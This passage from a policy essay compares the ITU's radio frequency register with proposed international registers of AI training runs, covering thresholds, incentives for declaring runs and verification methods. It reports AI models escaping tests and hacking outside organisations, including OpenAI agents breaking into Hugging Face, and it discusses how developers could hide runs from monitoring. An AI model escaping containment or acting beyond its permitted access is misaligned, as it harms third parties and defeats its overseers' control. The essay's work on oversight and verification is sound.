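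The two drafts differ on whether a state may proceed without an answer. Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a state may go ahead if the treaty's agency has not answered after 30 days, although the agency can extend the period without limit by giving notice, and the state can appeal against excessive delay. Radio rules also treat silence as consent, but they hold it against a state that fails to answer, not against the supervising agency. Sixteen H100 chips reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so at the lower end of the band the 30-day wait could be four times as long as the training.

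Other proposals set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give figures. Two of these would regulate runs from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban them above 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. Scher and colleagues' draft would start regulating clusters at 16 H100 chips, while the other two would start at the equivalent of about 100 and 1,000. Scholefield and colleagues found that the starting thresholds in earlier drafts ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal under one of these texts and would not need to be declared under another.

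Scher and colleagues set their ban slightly below the compute of models such as DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. They do not know where the danger begins, and they want a buffer against better algorithms. A register that banned nothing could start much higher, because setting its threshold too high would lose information but would not in itself let a dangerous model through.

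Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a conditional AI safety treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would face audits of the model, their information security and their management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risk was unacceptable. The proposal keeps the compute filter for deciding which developers are covered, but incorporates part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument by directing much of the examination at the company.

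These proposals cover models already in use much less thoroughly. Scher and colleagues' technical body can ask for a copy of the final model, but their draft concentrates on preventing dangerous training, and they say that controls on the use of models would be more invasive. A government using such a register to trace an attack might find every large cluster in the world but not which models were produced there. States could partly close this gap by numbering each declared run and requiring developers to quote the numbers of all the runs behind a model when they release it. A variant that a stranger made from published weights would probably have no number.

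## Why a state would declare its training runs

A treaty can oblige states to declare their training runs, but each state has to want to join it and then has to report honestly. In radio, most states do both without much pressure. Someone who takes the Master Register as a precedent would argue roughly as follows:

1. States record their frequencies because an entry protects them.
2. They need the protection because one station's signal can spoil another's reception.
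3. The Bureau can grant it because states have agreed on rules against which it checks each notice.
4. Training runs resemble radio stations in these respects.
5. States would therefore declare their training runs if an international office kept a register of them.

This argument is a reconstruction, since neither the ITU nor the AI proposals put it in this form. Statements 1 to 3 are true of radio. Statement 4 is false as it stands, because an entry would not protect a training run, one run does not disturb another, and governments have no agreed table of permitted runs. The conclusion could still hold if AI had a substitute for each of these missing features.

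### Chips as a reward

Satellite operators need their governments to file because their frequencies are at risk otherwise. AI developers can train as before without a declaration, so governments that want declarations would have to offer something in return.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to the most advanced AI chips as an incentive. National laws would require companies to tell their government about a frontier training run before it begins. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards for these laws and check whether states applied them. Under a further treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, member states would export large quantities of these chips only to states that the agency had found compliant, though other states could qualify later. The nuclear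 Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly bars its parties from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

Belfield expects the threat to work because chips go out of date within months or years, so no country can rely on a stockpile for long. The companies that make the chips and the machines needed to produce them are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a few governments would have to agree. Ordinary computing would continue as before, because the chips concerned are less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips.

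Belfield concedes that buyers would try to smuggle chips, build their own or find ways to train with fewer. But American export controls already give them the same incentives, and most assessments at the time found little smuggling. The agreement would also divide states into those allowed to have the technology and those not, which large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent. China might see it as another hostile measure. Belfield answers that the existing controls cut China off, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

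The reward would nevertheless have the least influence on the United States and China, whose declarations matter most. The United States would keep getting chips whatever it declared, since it is hard to imagine Taiwan or the Netherlands cutting it off. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. The reward would mainly influence countries that buy advanced chips and host data centres but do not make the chips.

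Some of these countries now face a restriction that has nothing to do with how they supervise AI. On 16 November 2026 the American government announced that exporters need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in third countries. It covers Singapore even though the country's prime minister had signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal for international oversight, eight weeks earlier. Washington could put Belfield's scheme in place quickly by making licences conditional on declaring large training runs, but the reports of the new rule mention no such condition.

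Chip access would also affect what states declare. In radio, each further entry protects one more assignment. Under Belfield's scheme, chip access goes to the state as a whole, so declaring an extra run would bring no further benefit. States would therefore have little reason to invent training runs. But a state that expected not to be caught would do best to leave out a run the agency might object to and keep its access to chips.

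### Markets and reassurance

Governments could instead offer access to their markets, admitting a model only if the developer's government had declared its training run. Laws in the EU, China and New York already make filing a condition of doing business. If they also required a declaration from the developer's government, a company with many European customers would press its own government to file, much as a satellite operator does. This is again an extrapolation, and it would give governments no reason to declare models that aren't sold, such as military models or those a developer keeps for its own research.

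A government that shut out undeclared models would also deprive its own citizens and companies of them. Europe could find this hard, because it has already had to seek access to American models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI delayed the wide release of their newest models under pressure from the Trump administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. This seems to have surprised other countries, and the EU then discussed access to the models with the American government.

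A state might also declare its runs to reassure a rival. If two governments each suspect the other of preparing a dangerous system in secret, both may hurry, and a credible declaration could slow them down. Belfield argues that governments will want proof that others are not undercutting their safety rules, and that they will not tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by not supervising them.

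A state with a secret project would still declare its harmless runs, and its rivals know this, so a declaration reassures them only as far as they can check it. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. When the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements in the early 1970s, each relied on its own satellites, aerial photographs and seismographs to watch the other.

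A truthful declaration could even cause alarm. If a state declared a run ten times larger than any before it, its rivals would learn how much compute they needed to keep up. The office could publish only a rough range for the run's size, but that would also reassure rivals less.

### Whether a race creates a shared interest

Once two neighbouring radio users know each other's frequencies, neither gains by moving onto the other's, unless it wants to jam the other. Publishing the register therefore prevents much of the interference. AI developers have no similar reason to avoid what their rivals are doing, and may prefer to keep their own training runs secret.

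The consequences of a training run can still cross a border. Agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites in 2026, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned in September that the world cannot afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He is concerned that developers may cut precautions to keep up with each other, leaving everyone less safe.

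Whether this danger gives rivals the same interest as radio users depends on how they weigh it against the advantage of being first. Suppose two states can each train cautiously or race, with invented scores for how well each fares. If both are cautious, each gets 8. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 4. Suppose also that if one or both race, there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident that lowers both states' scores by *L*. The table shows one state's average score.

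| This state's choice | The other is cautious | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 2 − 0.2*L* |
| Races | 10 − 0.2*L* | 4 − 0.2*L* |

If *L* is 5, a state facing a cautious rival gets 9 by racing and 8 by being cautious. Facing a racing rival, it gets 3 by racing and 1 by being cautious. It races whatever the other does, so a register of the other's plans would not change its behaviour. If *L* is 20, racing against a cautious rival brings only 6. Each state then prefers caution if it trusts the other to be cautious too, but races if it suspects the other of racing. Here a register could help, as it does in radio, because each state lacks reliable knowledge of the other's plans. The threshold between the two cases is *L* = 10, where racing alone and shared caution are equally good.

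The two leading AI powers do not seem to agree on how large *L* is. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping called on China and the United States to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. President Trump told the summit that the technology was almost entirely positive, with some negative aspects that needed care, and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, Veja reports. Public speeches are imperfect evidence of what leaders believe, but if Trump meant what he said, he thinks such regulation would do the United States more harm than it would prevent.

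States also have a more equal interest in a radio register than they would in an AI register. Every state has transmitters, so every state files entries and relies on those of others. Belfield expects the regulation of frontier AI to concern five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Most states would therefore have nothing to declare and would only read the register. The United States and China would probably supply most of the entries, and each has intelligence services that can find out about the other's training runs without a register.

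Nuclear energy posed a similar problem, since few countries had the technology when the IAEA began in 1957. The agency therefore has two tasks, to supervise nuclear energy and to spread its benefits. Belfield wants a new AI agency to do both, spreading the benefits by helping members gain skills and computing power. This could attract states without large developers, but it gives states that have them no new reason to declare their training runs.

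### Rules to check a declaration against

An AI office would have nothing like the Table of Frequency Allocations to check a declaration against.

A register of training runs could begin with few rules and few entries, since radio registration and the IAEA also started small. States declared radio stations to a common office for two decades before they drew up the first table of frequency allocations in 1927. According to Belfield, the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding. By 2024, 178 of the UN's 193 members belonged to the IAEA.

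The early radio list was useful from the start because a ship's operator could look up which coast stations to call. A list of training runs would have no such everyday use for the people filing entries. Its readers would be supervisors and competitors, and the filers would benefit only once later rules were in place.

Belfield describes how the rules might develop. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine the same models and compare methods. If they all agreed on the right series of tests for a certain danger, governments could write that standard into their laws. An office could then check whether a declared run came with a plan for those tests. Belfield also writes that the compute thresholds in national rules had all settled at around 10²⁶ FLOP, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower.

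At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments planned to define which levels of AI risk would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. More than two years after Seoul, the leaders who signed the Call for Control still referred to "capability thresholds" without naming one.

States may find it easier to agree on forbidden uses than on permitted sizes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, advised the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 to begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). Trump and Xi seem to have reached another narrow agreement in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part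 in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Agreements about how AI is used would give a registration office little to check. Nobody can tell from the compute, place and dates of a training run what users will later ask the model to design, or whether an officer will confirm the model's choice of target.

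### Ten permitted runs a year

Whether states declare too much or too little depends on what they gain by declaring. Suppose a treaty allows ten frontier runs a year worldwide, the office allots them in order of declaration, and declaring costs almost nothing. Six developers each plan two runs, which is two more in total than the treaty allows. Their governments all file as soon as the list opens, so the office draws lots to decide the order.

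If every government files honestly, a developer has a 68 per cent chance (10/12 × 9/11) of getting both the places it needs. A government can improve its developer's chance by filing ten declarations, eight of them for runs that nobody plans. The table shows how likely a developer is to get at least two places.

| Who files what | Total declarations | Chance for a developer with two declarations | Chance for a developer with ten |
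|---|---|---|---|
| All six file two | 12 | 68% | |
| One files ten, five file two | 20 | 24% | Over 99.9% |
| Five file ten, one files two | 52 | 3% | 63% |
| All six file ten | 60 | | 53% |

The first government to file ten makes its developer almost certain of both places and cuts the others' chances to about a third of what they were. Any government that stays honest while the rest file ten leaves its developer with almost no chance. So all six end up filing ten, and every developer is worse off than when all six governments were honest, because some developers now hold more places than they can use. On average, 1.6 of the ten places stay empty while other developers wait. Of the 60 declarations, 48 are for runs that nobody intends to carry out, so the register would also greatly exaggerate the amount of AI development. Governments with no developer could join in and lease their places,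 as Tonga did with its orbital positions.

Suppose the treaty sets no limit and a declaration brings only inspectors. Nobody would declare a fictitious run. Declaring a real one has a cost *d*, in delay, staff time and exposed secrets. An undeclared run has a chance *q* of coming to light, which brings a penalty *F*. A developer that cares only about money stays silent whenever *d* is greater than *qF*. If declaring costs $5 million and one hidden run in five comes to light, such a developer will declare only if the penalty exceeds $25 million. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day would take more than 68 years to reach that sum, though it applies to failing to file a short form, and filing one costs far less than $5 million.

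A register can also reward each declaration and penalise silence. If the reward is *R*, a developer declares a real run when *R* + *qF* is greater than *d*. It declares an invented run when *R* is greater than *c*, the cost of a false declaration. The office gets honest declarations, and only those, if

*d* − *qF* < *R* < *c*.

With the same $5 million and one-in-five chance of detection, and a penalty of $10 million, *R* has to be more than $3 million, and a false declaration has to cost more than *R*. Satellite filings often fail the second condition because a place in the queue can be worth far more than the filing fee, so speculative filings are common. A register that offers only inspection has an *R* of zero, so it depends entirely on the penalty and the chance of detection. The formula leaves out governments' motives other than money.

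### Which proof-of-use rules carry over

If declarations did bring a reward, a register of training runs would need rules like those ITU has developed against paper satellites. Some of those rules would work better for AI than they do for radio.

The best example is the rule that a filer must name the satellite's manufacturer, although it probably removes few paper satellites. An AI office could require every declaration to name the cluster that will perform the training run, then add up the declarations for each cluster. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example can perform about 3.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If a government filed ten such runs for this cluster in one year, an official could see on the day of filing that at least seven were impossible. A government could get around the rule by naming clusters that nobody has built, so the office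 would have to accept only clusters that exist or are under construction.

A deadline for starting would also work for training runs, but it would be set in weeks rather than years. If a developer lost its place by not starting within, say, 60 days of the planned date, the office could give the place to the next developer on the list, and few of the ten places would stay empty all year.

Resolution 35 reduces a constellation's entry to what the holder has actually used. The office could do the same for training runs only if it could divide the reward, such as by granting shares of the cap on total compute imagined earlier. This would not work with ten indivisible places, because a run either takes place or does not. A test of continuous operation, like the 90 days required of geostationary satellites, would be awkward because training stops whenever hardware fails or engineers change something.

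A refundable deposit could discourage over-declaring directly. In the example, a developer that alone files ten declarations wins five places on average and uses two. Its gain is small, since it could have expected 1.67 places by filing honestly and now has two, an improvement of a third of a place. If the office keeps the deposit *D* for every place that a developer wins and leaves unused, the developer loses three deposits on average. When a place is worth *V*, and nobody may sell spare places, over-declaring stops paying once 3*D* is greater than *V*/3, or

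*D* > *V*/9.

If waiting a year for the next allotment would cost the developer $90 million, a deposit of just over $10 million would be enough. Deposits for satellites would put poor states at a disadvantage, but this matters less for training runs. Belfield expects frontier runs to cost billions of dollars soon, and anyone who can raise that much can raise another $10 million.

All these rules apply only to declared runs, so they would not help with undeclared ones. If registering a run brought only inspection, the register would need a way to find the runs missing from it.

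### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

No group of governments had proposed a register of training runs by then, but several had asked for parts of what one would need.

President Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026. The list Stubb published has 22 names, from 20 states and the European Commission. The signatories want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a capability threshold is crossed. Støre compared such an institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). This suggests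 an agency that inspects, whereas ITU mainly records what states tell it. As the Hindustan Times (2026) points out, the leaders did not create an agency or a duty to test, and governments would still have to negotiate both.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. ChannelNews reported that India had not signed three days later either, and suspected that some of the absent governments wanted to lead their own initiative.

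On 9 November, President Macron gathered governments and companies for the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, begins with the signatories reaffirming their "shared interest and common responsibility". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. All of these governments except France had also backed the September appeal. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

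The Paris Call includes the nearest thing to an international register that governments endorsed in 2026. The signatories will work towards a public repository of non-sensitive information from risk assessments, in a standard format that lets readers compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. The common format is a modest step forward, but the repository would cover only the results of assessments, and companies could choose what to submit. The declaration is not binding, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. In return, the governments promise to develop laws that give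 companies more certainty. A register would need rewards of this kind, but this one is small, and companies would receive it whether or not they contributed to the repository.

Britain took part in the Paris meeting but wants to pursue standards through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 12 November it also agreed with Norway, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, to promote "more complementary and interoperable" international rules. If the G20 does adopt standards, the United States and China will both take part in the negotiations, which neither did for the two appeals.

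Under one industry proposal, companies rather than states would submit AI models for review. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants a standards body of independent technical experts, funded by the leading AI firms and modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that oversees American securities brokers. The Los Angeles Times reports that developers would submit a new model for up to 30 days of testing before release, and that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan thoughtful, and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point.

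Companies might accept such reviews because the alternative is less predictable. Hassabis argued that settling releases case by case with the government could not last long. But the body would see a model only after training, and no government would be responsible for what a company submitted. One AI leader, whom the newspaper did not name, warned that an industry agreement would not be enough without the American government.

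The United States has preferred to deal with China directly. In September the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two governments had not settled the channel's details when Trump and Xi met on 19 November.

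An incident channel gives each side some of the reassurance that a register might. When a government warns its rival of an accident, the rival has reason to believe the warning because the admission is embarrassing. But the warning comes after the accident and doesn't cover the government's plans. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, with their dispute over chip exports unresolved.

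ITU's members could have taken up AI registration at the Doha conference in November 2026, where 179 states agreed on the union's work for the next four years. Their priorities include radio frequencies for exploring the moon, according to IT-Online, but not AI registration. The next such conference is due in 2030, so any AI register created before then will probably have to begin somewhere else.

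## Publishing and checking declarations

A register is useful only if its entries are roughly true, but the Bureau does not send inspectors to the transmitters in the Master Register. It relies on other governments to read what a state has declared, and on anyone whose reception suffers to complain.

### How radio users check each other

The Bureau's circular sends every notice to every administration. Circular 3075, from June 2026, contained 6,612 notices for terrestrial stations, according to ITU. Presumably no regulator studies them all. Each regulator checks the small part of the list that affects it, which is stations near its borders or on frequencies it depends on, because its own users will suffer if it misses something.

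The 2023 conference extended this kind of checking to satellite networks that go through advance publication. A state may notify such a network years after first describing it, and the data may have changed. ITU's *11.28.1 Comment Submission Guide* explains that a government can send comments to the filing state if it expects the changes to cause unacceptable interference to its own networks. The Bureau publishes the comments on its website, and the two governments must then look for a solution together. For example, a government could object publicly if another state described a weak beam in 2026 and notified a much stronger one in 2028.

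The notices can show that two declarations conflict, but whether a station operates as declared becomes clear only once it is in use. An administration affected by interference complains to the one responsible for the source. According to ITU's *Harmful interference (Terrestrial services)* (2024), the responsible administration must acknowledge the complaint as soon as possible, though this does not mean accepting blame. The Bureau can ask other countries to measure the signal if the case reaches it.

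Those measurements come from monitoring stations that governments have set up on their own territory and designated for international use. A regular short-wave monitoring programme identifies stations that break the rules and shares the data with countries that have no equipment of their own. Another programme has monitored the band used by satellite distress beacons since 1987. According to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Satellite Systems* (2020), seven countries, including Germany, China and Brazil, had also agreed by October 2020 to take measurements in satellite cases. Monitoring stations can check transmitters from a distance, without permission to enter a building.

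A complaint can also expose transmitters that nobody declared. Jordan and Egypt reported interference with satellite navigation, and Israel at first said it could find no matching source on its territory. After meetings in July 2025, Israel promised to transmit interfering signals only against an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no longer than 15 minutes. According to the ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, nobody had complained again by the Board's 100th meeting.

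This way of checking has limits. According to the 2020 paper, there is "no real enforcement mechanism" and a solution depends on goodwill. Some operators run a satellite without ever starting the required coordination, presenting others with a fait accompli. Small breaches may go unnoticed because engineers build in a margin of extra signal strength, as ITU's *Radio Interference* explains. Other operators also notice only signals that are too strong. They are not disturbed by a satellite that is weaker than its entry or was never built, which is why paper satellites needed separate rules on proof of use.

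### Which conditions hold for AI

Checking radio declarations therefore depends on published entries, readers with a reason to study them, and breaches that harm someone who can trace the source. An AI register would certainly have such readers. Rival governments and developers would probably study a list of planned training runs more closely than any regulator studies the ITU's circular, partly to learn how far behind they were.

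Developers and governments would resist publication, because rivals could learn things from a published entry on a training run that they could not learn any other way. A radio entry reveals little, since anyone with the right receiver can measure the signal once the station is on the air, but a training run gives off no such signal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, says major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security.

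An undeclared run usually has no victim either, because it doesn't interfere with anyone's reception, but there can be one if a model escapes. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share open models. Hugging Face described more attacks than any human could have carried out, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026).

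Hugging Face noticed the attack and made it public on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its incident report of August 2026. If the developer had been less willing to investigate itself or admit what it found, the victim might not have learned who was responsible. Nor could anyone tell from the attack how much compute had gone into the models. By contrast, a country that suffers radio interference can often locate the transmitter from the signal itself.

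### Declarations that only the authority reads

The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty does not publish declarations. A state declares a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the treaty's agency and must give the agency's staff supervised access to all the training data. The agency logs access to the data and guards against copying. It can monitor the run and ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause.

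The agency keeps all this from the other members unless it decides that a run breaks the treaty. It must then give every member enough information to judge whether there was a violation.

Companies would want this secrecy, and it also serves the treaty's purpose. The declaration includes all the training code, and publishing it would help other developers train the stronger models the treaty is meant to prevent.

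The drawback of keeping entries confidential is that nobody outside the agency can compare them with what they already know. Suppose a state declares a run on 2,000 chips, and a rival has satellite photographs suggesting that the building holds 20,000. If the entry were public, the rival could point out the discrepancy the same day. Under the draft, the rival does not know what the state declared, and the agency may not have the photographs.

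If the agency reported no violations, members also could not tell whether every declaration was honest or the staff had missed something. They would have to trust the agency, whereas a government that doubts a finding by the ITU's Bureau can repeat the calculation from published data. If the agency did announce a violation, the other members would first see the details in the middle of a dispute. An office that holds the training code for hundreds of runs would also be an obvious target for spies. The draft calls for "robust security practices", but its article on training does not describe them.

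States could publish part of each declaration, such as the state, the data centre, the dates and a rough range of compute, while the code and data stayed with the agency. Rivals could check the published details against their own satellite photographs without learning much about the developer's methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even locations and computing capacity can reveal strategic information, but this matters less for a site that is already visible from space.

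A state could also publish a digital fingerprint of the confidential part on the day it files. If a dispute arose, anyone who saw the full file could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had altered the confidential part since. The draft's article on training provides for neither arrangement; both are extrapolations.

### Power, heat and buildings

No victim will report an undeclared run, so an authority has to search for such runs, and the easiest thing to find is the data centre. According to Scher and colleagues, one H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. Its large transmission lines are visible even in publicly available satellite images, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Scher and colleagues add that governments can share electricity data more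 readily than most intelligence.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection of data centres as highly feasible within a year. It cautions that images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, and that data centres can look like other industrial buildings, though their cooling equipment may be the best way to identify them.

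Size is the main limitation. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the threshold for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, those chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The table shows how long one site of this size would need.

| Size of the run | Time needed | Where the figure matters |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 days | Ban in the If Anyone Builds It draft |
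| 10²⁵ FLOP | 39 days | EU threshold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 390 days | New York, Illinois and California thresholds |

Satellites could therefore support a register that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP fairly well, unless a developer linked several small sites. They would do little to enforce a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site too small to detect reliably could break it in under a week. Scher and colleagues would require registration for clusters of 16 chips, which draw only about 11 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary office.

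*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden sites would fail before other kinds of control do. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so there would be more buildings to search. They also have fewer employees who could reveal them.

### Records of chip sales

Recording each chip's path from the factory to the data centre works however small the site is. Few companies would have to keep such records. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Tracking is technically sufficient today for newly made chips, according to the paper, but its analysis excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which could easily decide whether states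 agree.

Tracking would come too late for the chips already sold. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. If 200,000 of them were in the wrong hands, they could fill 20 sites, each near the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

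Even when the owner of chips is known, their location may not be. Epoch AI located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large buildings. Chips could report their own location, but an owner could tamper with the mechanism or feed it a false GPS signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that current chips are secure enough to prevent this.

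The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting it computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. The board calls this technically feasible. The provider could see at once that a customer had no declaration, which makes the provider the closest equivalent to a radio operator that suffers interference. The risk of losing its own permission to operate could give it a reason to refuse access. But the check would not cover developers that own their data centres, and those that rent could use a provider in a country outside the scheme.

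### Inspections and checkpoints

Satellite images can raise suspicions about a site, but settling them requires someone to go inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining satellite images, news reports and suppliers' documents with inspections of suspect sites. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so the firms that sell those parts may know of a site that the owner has not declared. Inspectors would look for hidden rooms. Cameras could then show whether anyone moved the chips, and would be easy to introduce because data centres already have them for security.

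Inspectors can count chips in an afternoon, but finding out what the chips are computing is harder. Power use may help distinguish training from answering customers' questions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more exact method, which works at the connection between the data centre and the outside world:

1. The verifier's equipment calculates a fingerprint of all the traffic that enters or leaves, and records the time.
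2. The operator declares the jobs that its machines carry out.
3. If the verifier later asks, the operator has to show that the declared jobs correspond to the recorded traffic.

An operator that had secretly trained a model in the cluster would have trouble explaining the incoming data and the outgoing model. The method is still research, published at a machine learning conference in 2026, and it explicitly excludes undeclared clusters.

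An inspector can also repeat the training between two checkpoints saved close together, using the declared code and data, and check whether the results agree. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² FLOP, or about 24 days on 16 H100s at 30 per cent of their peak speed. The inspector can test a checkpoint's abilities too, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers present techniques inadequate for verifying what a model has learned internally.

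A developer would be reluctant to hand over a checkpoint, because the weights are its product. The board suggests several ways round this. The newest chips offer "confidential computing", in which the developer and evaluator agree on a program, each supplies secret inputs, and both see only the result, though the board does not expect this to withstand every attack by a state. Rival governments could also build and guard a neutral data centre together. Fitting power and traffic meters to existing machines would be simpler, but the meters cannot show what the machines are calculating.

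Chips that can prove what they have computed would solve much of the problem, if anyone can make them. The board collected expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. It therefore recommends starting with self-reporting and tamper-resistant records, and it also lists protection for whistleblowers. An employee who knows about an undeclared run could report it, as a radio operator suffering interference would, but at considerable personal risk.

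### Testing deployed models

Once a model is on public sale, checking it becomes much easier. Anyone abroad can open an account and repeat the tests the developer reported. If an entry states that a model refuses to help with hacking, researchers can try to make it help. They can also ask the same questions every month and notice when a supplier has replaced one model with another without announcing it.

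Outsiders can estimate training compute only roughly. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders would probably notice if a developer declared 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁶, but they probably would not notice if it declared 9 × 10²⁴ for a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, even though the declared figure is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the true one is above it.

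Outsiders cannot check models that developers keep for their own use, and early access for foreign testers depends on the developer's government. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models until 11 October 2026, according to CNA.

Incidents can expose errors in declarations for both kinds of model. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists several disclosures that followed OpenAI's. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during testing, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test of its cyber abilities, and one of Meta's models went onto the internet on its own and hacked another company. If the developers had declared that these models could not reach outside systems, each incident would have shown that an entry was wrong.

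Outsiders have begun to watch for such attacks. A San Francisco laboratory reported on 30 September that an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. The laboratory's work resembles that of a radio monitoring station, but it can observe only models that act on the open internet.

### A registry of security incidents

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about AI models capable of cyberattacks. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing such models and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They want the registry to become public eventually. In the meantime, they want developers to keep these models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and they consider voluntary commitments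 insufficient. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) presents the letter chiefly as a push to make breaches public.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a danger to humanity's existence. The signatories partly agree with him about the cause of some incidents, which their letter calls "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. A registry would be useful in either case, since a few years of entries would show whether better engineering had reduced the number of escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue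 AI systems.

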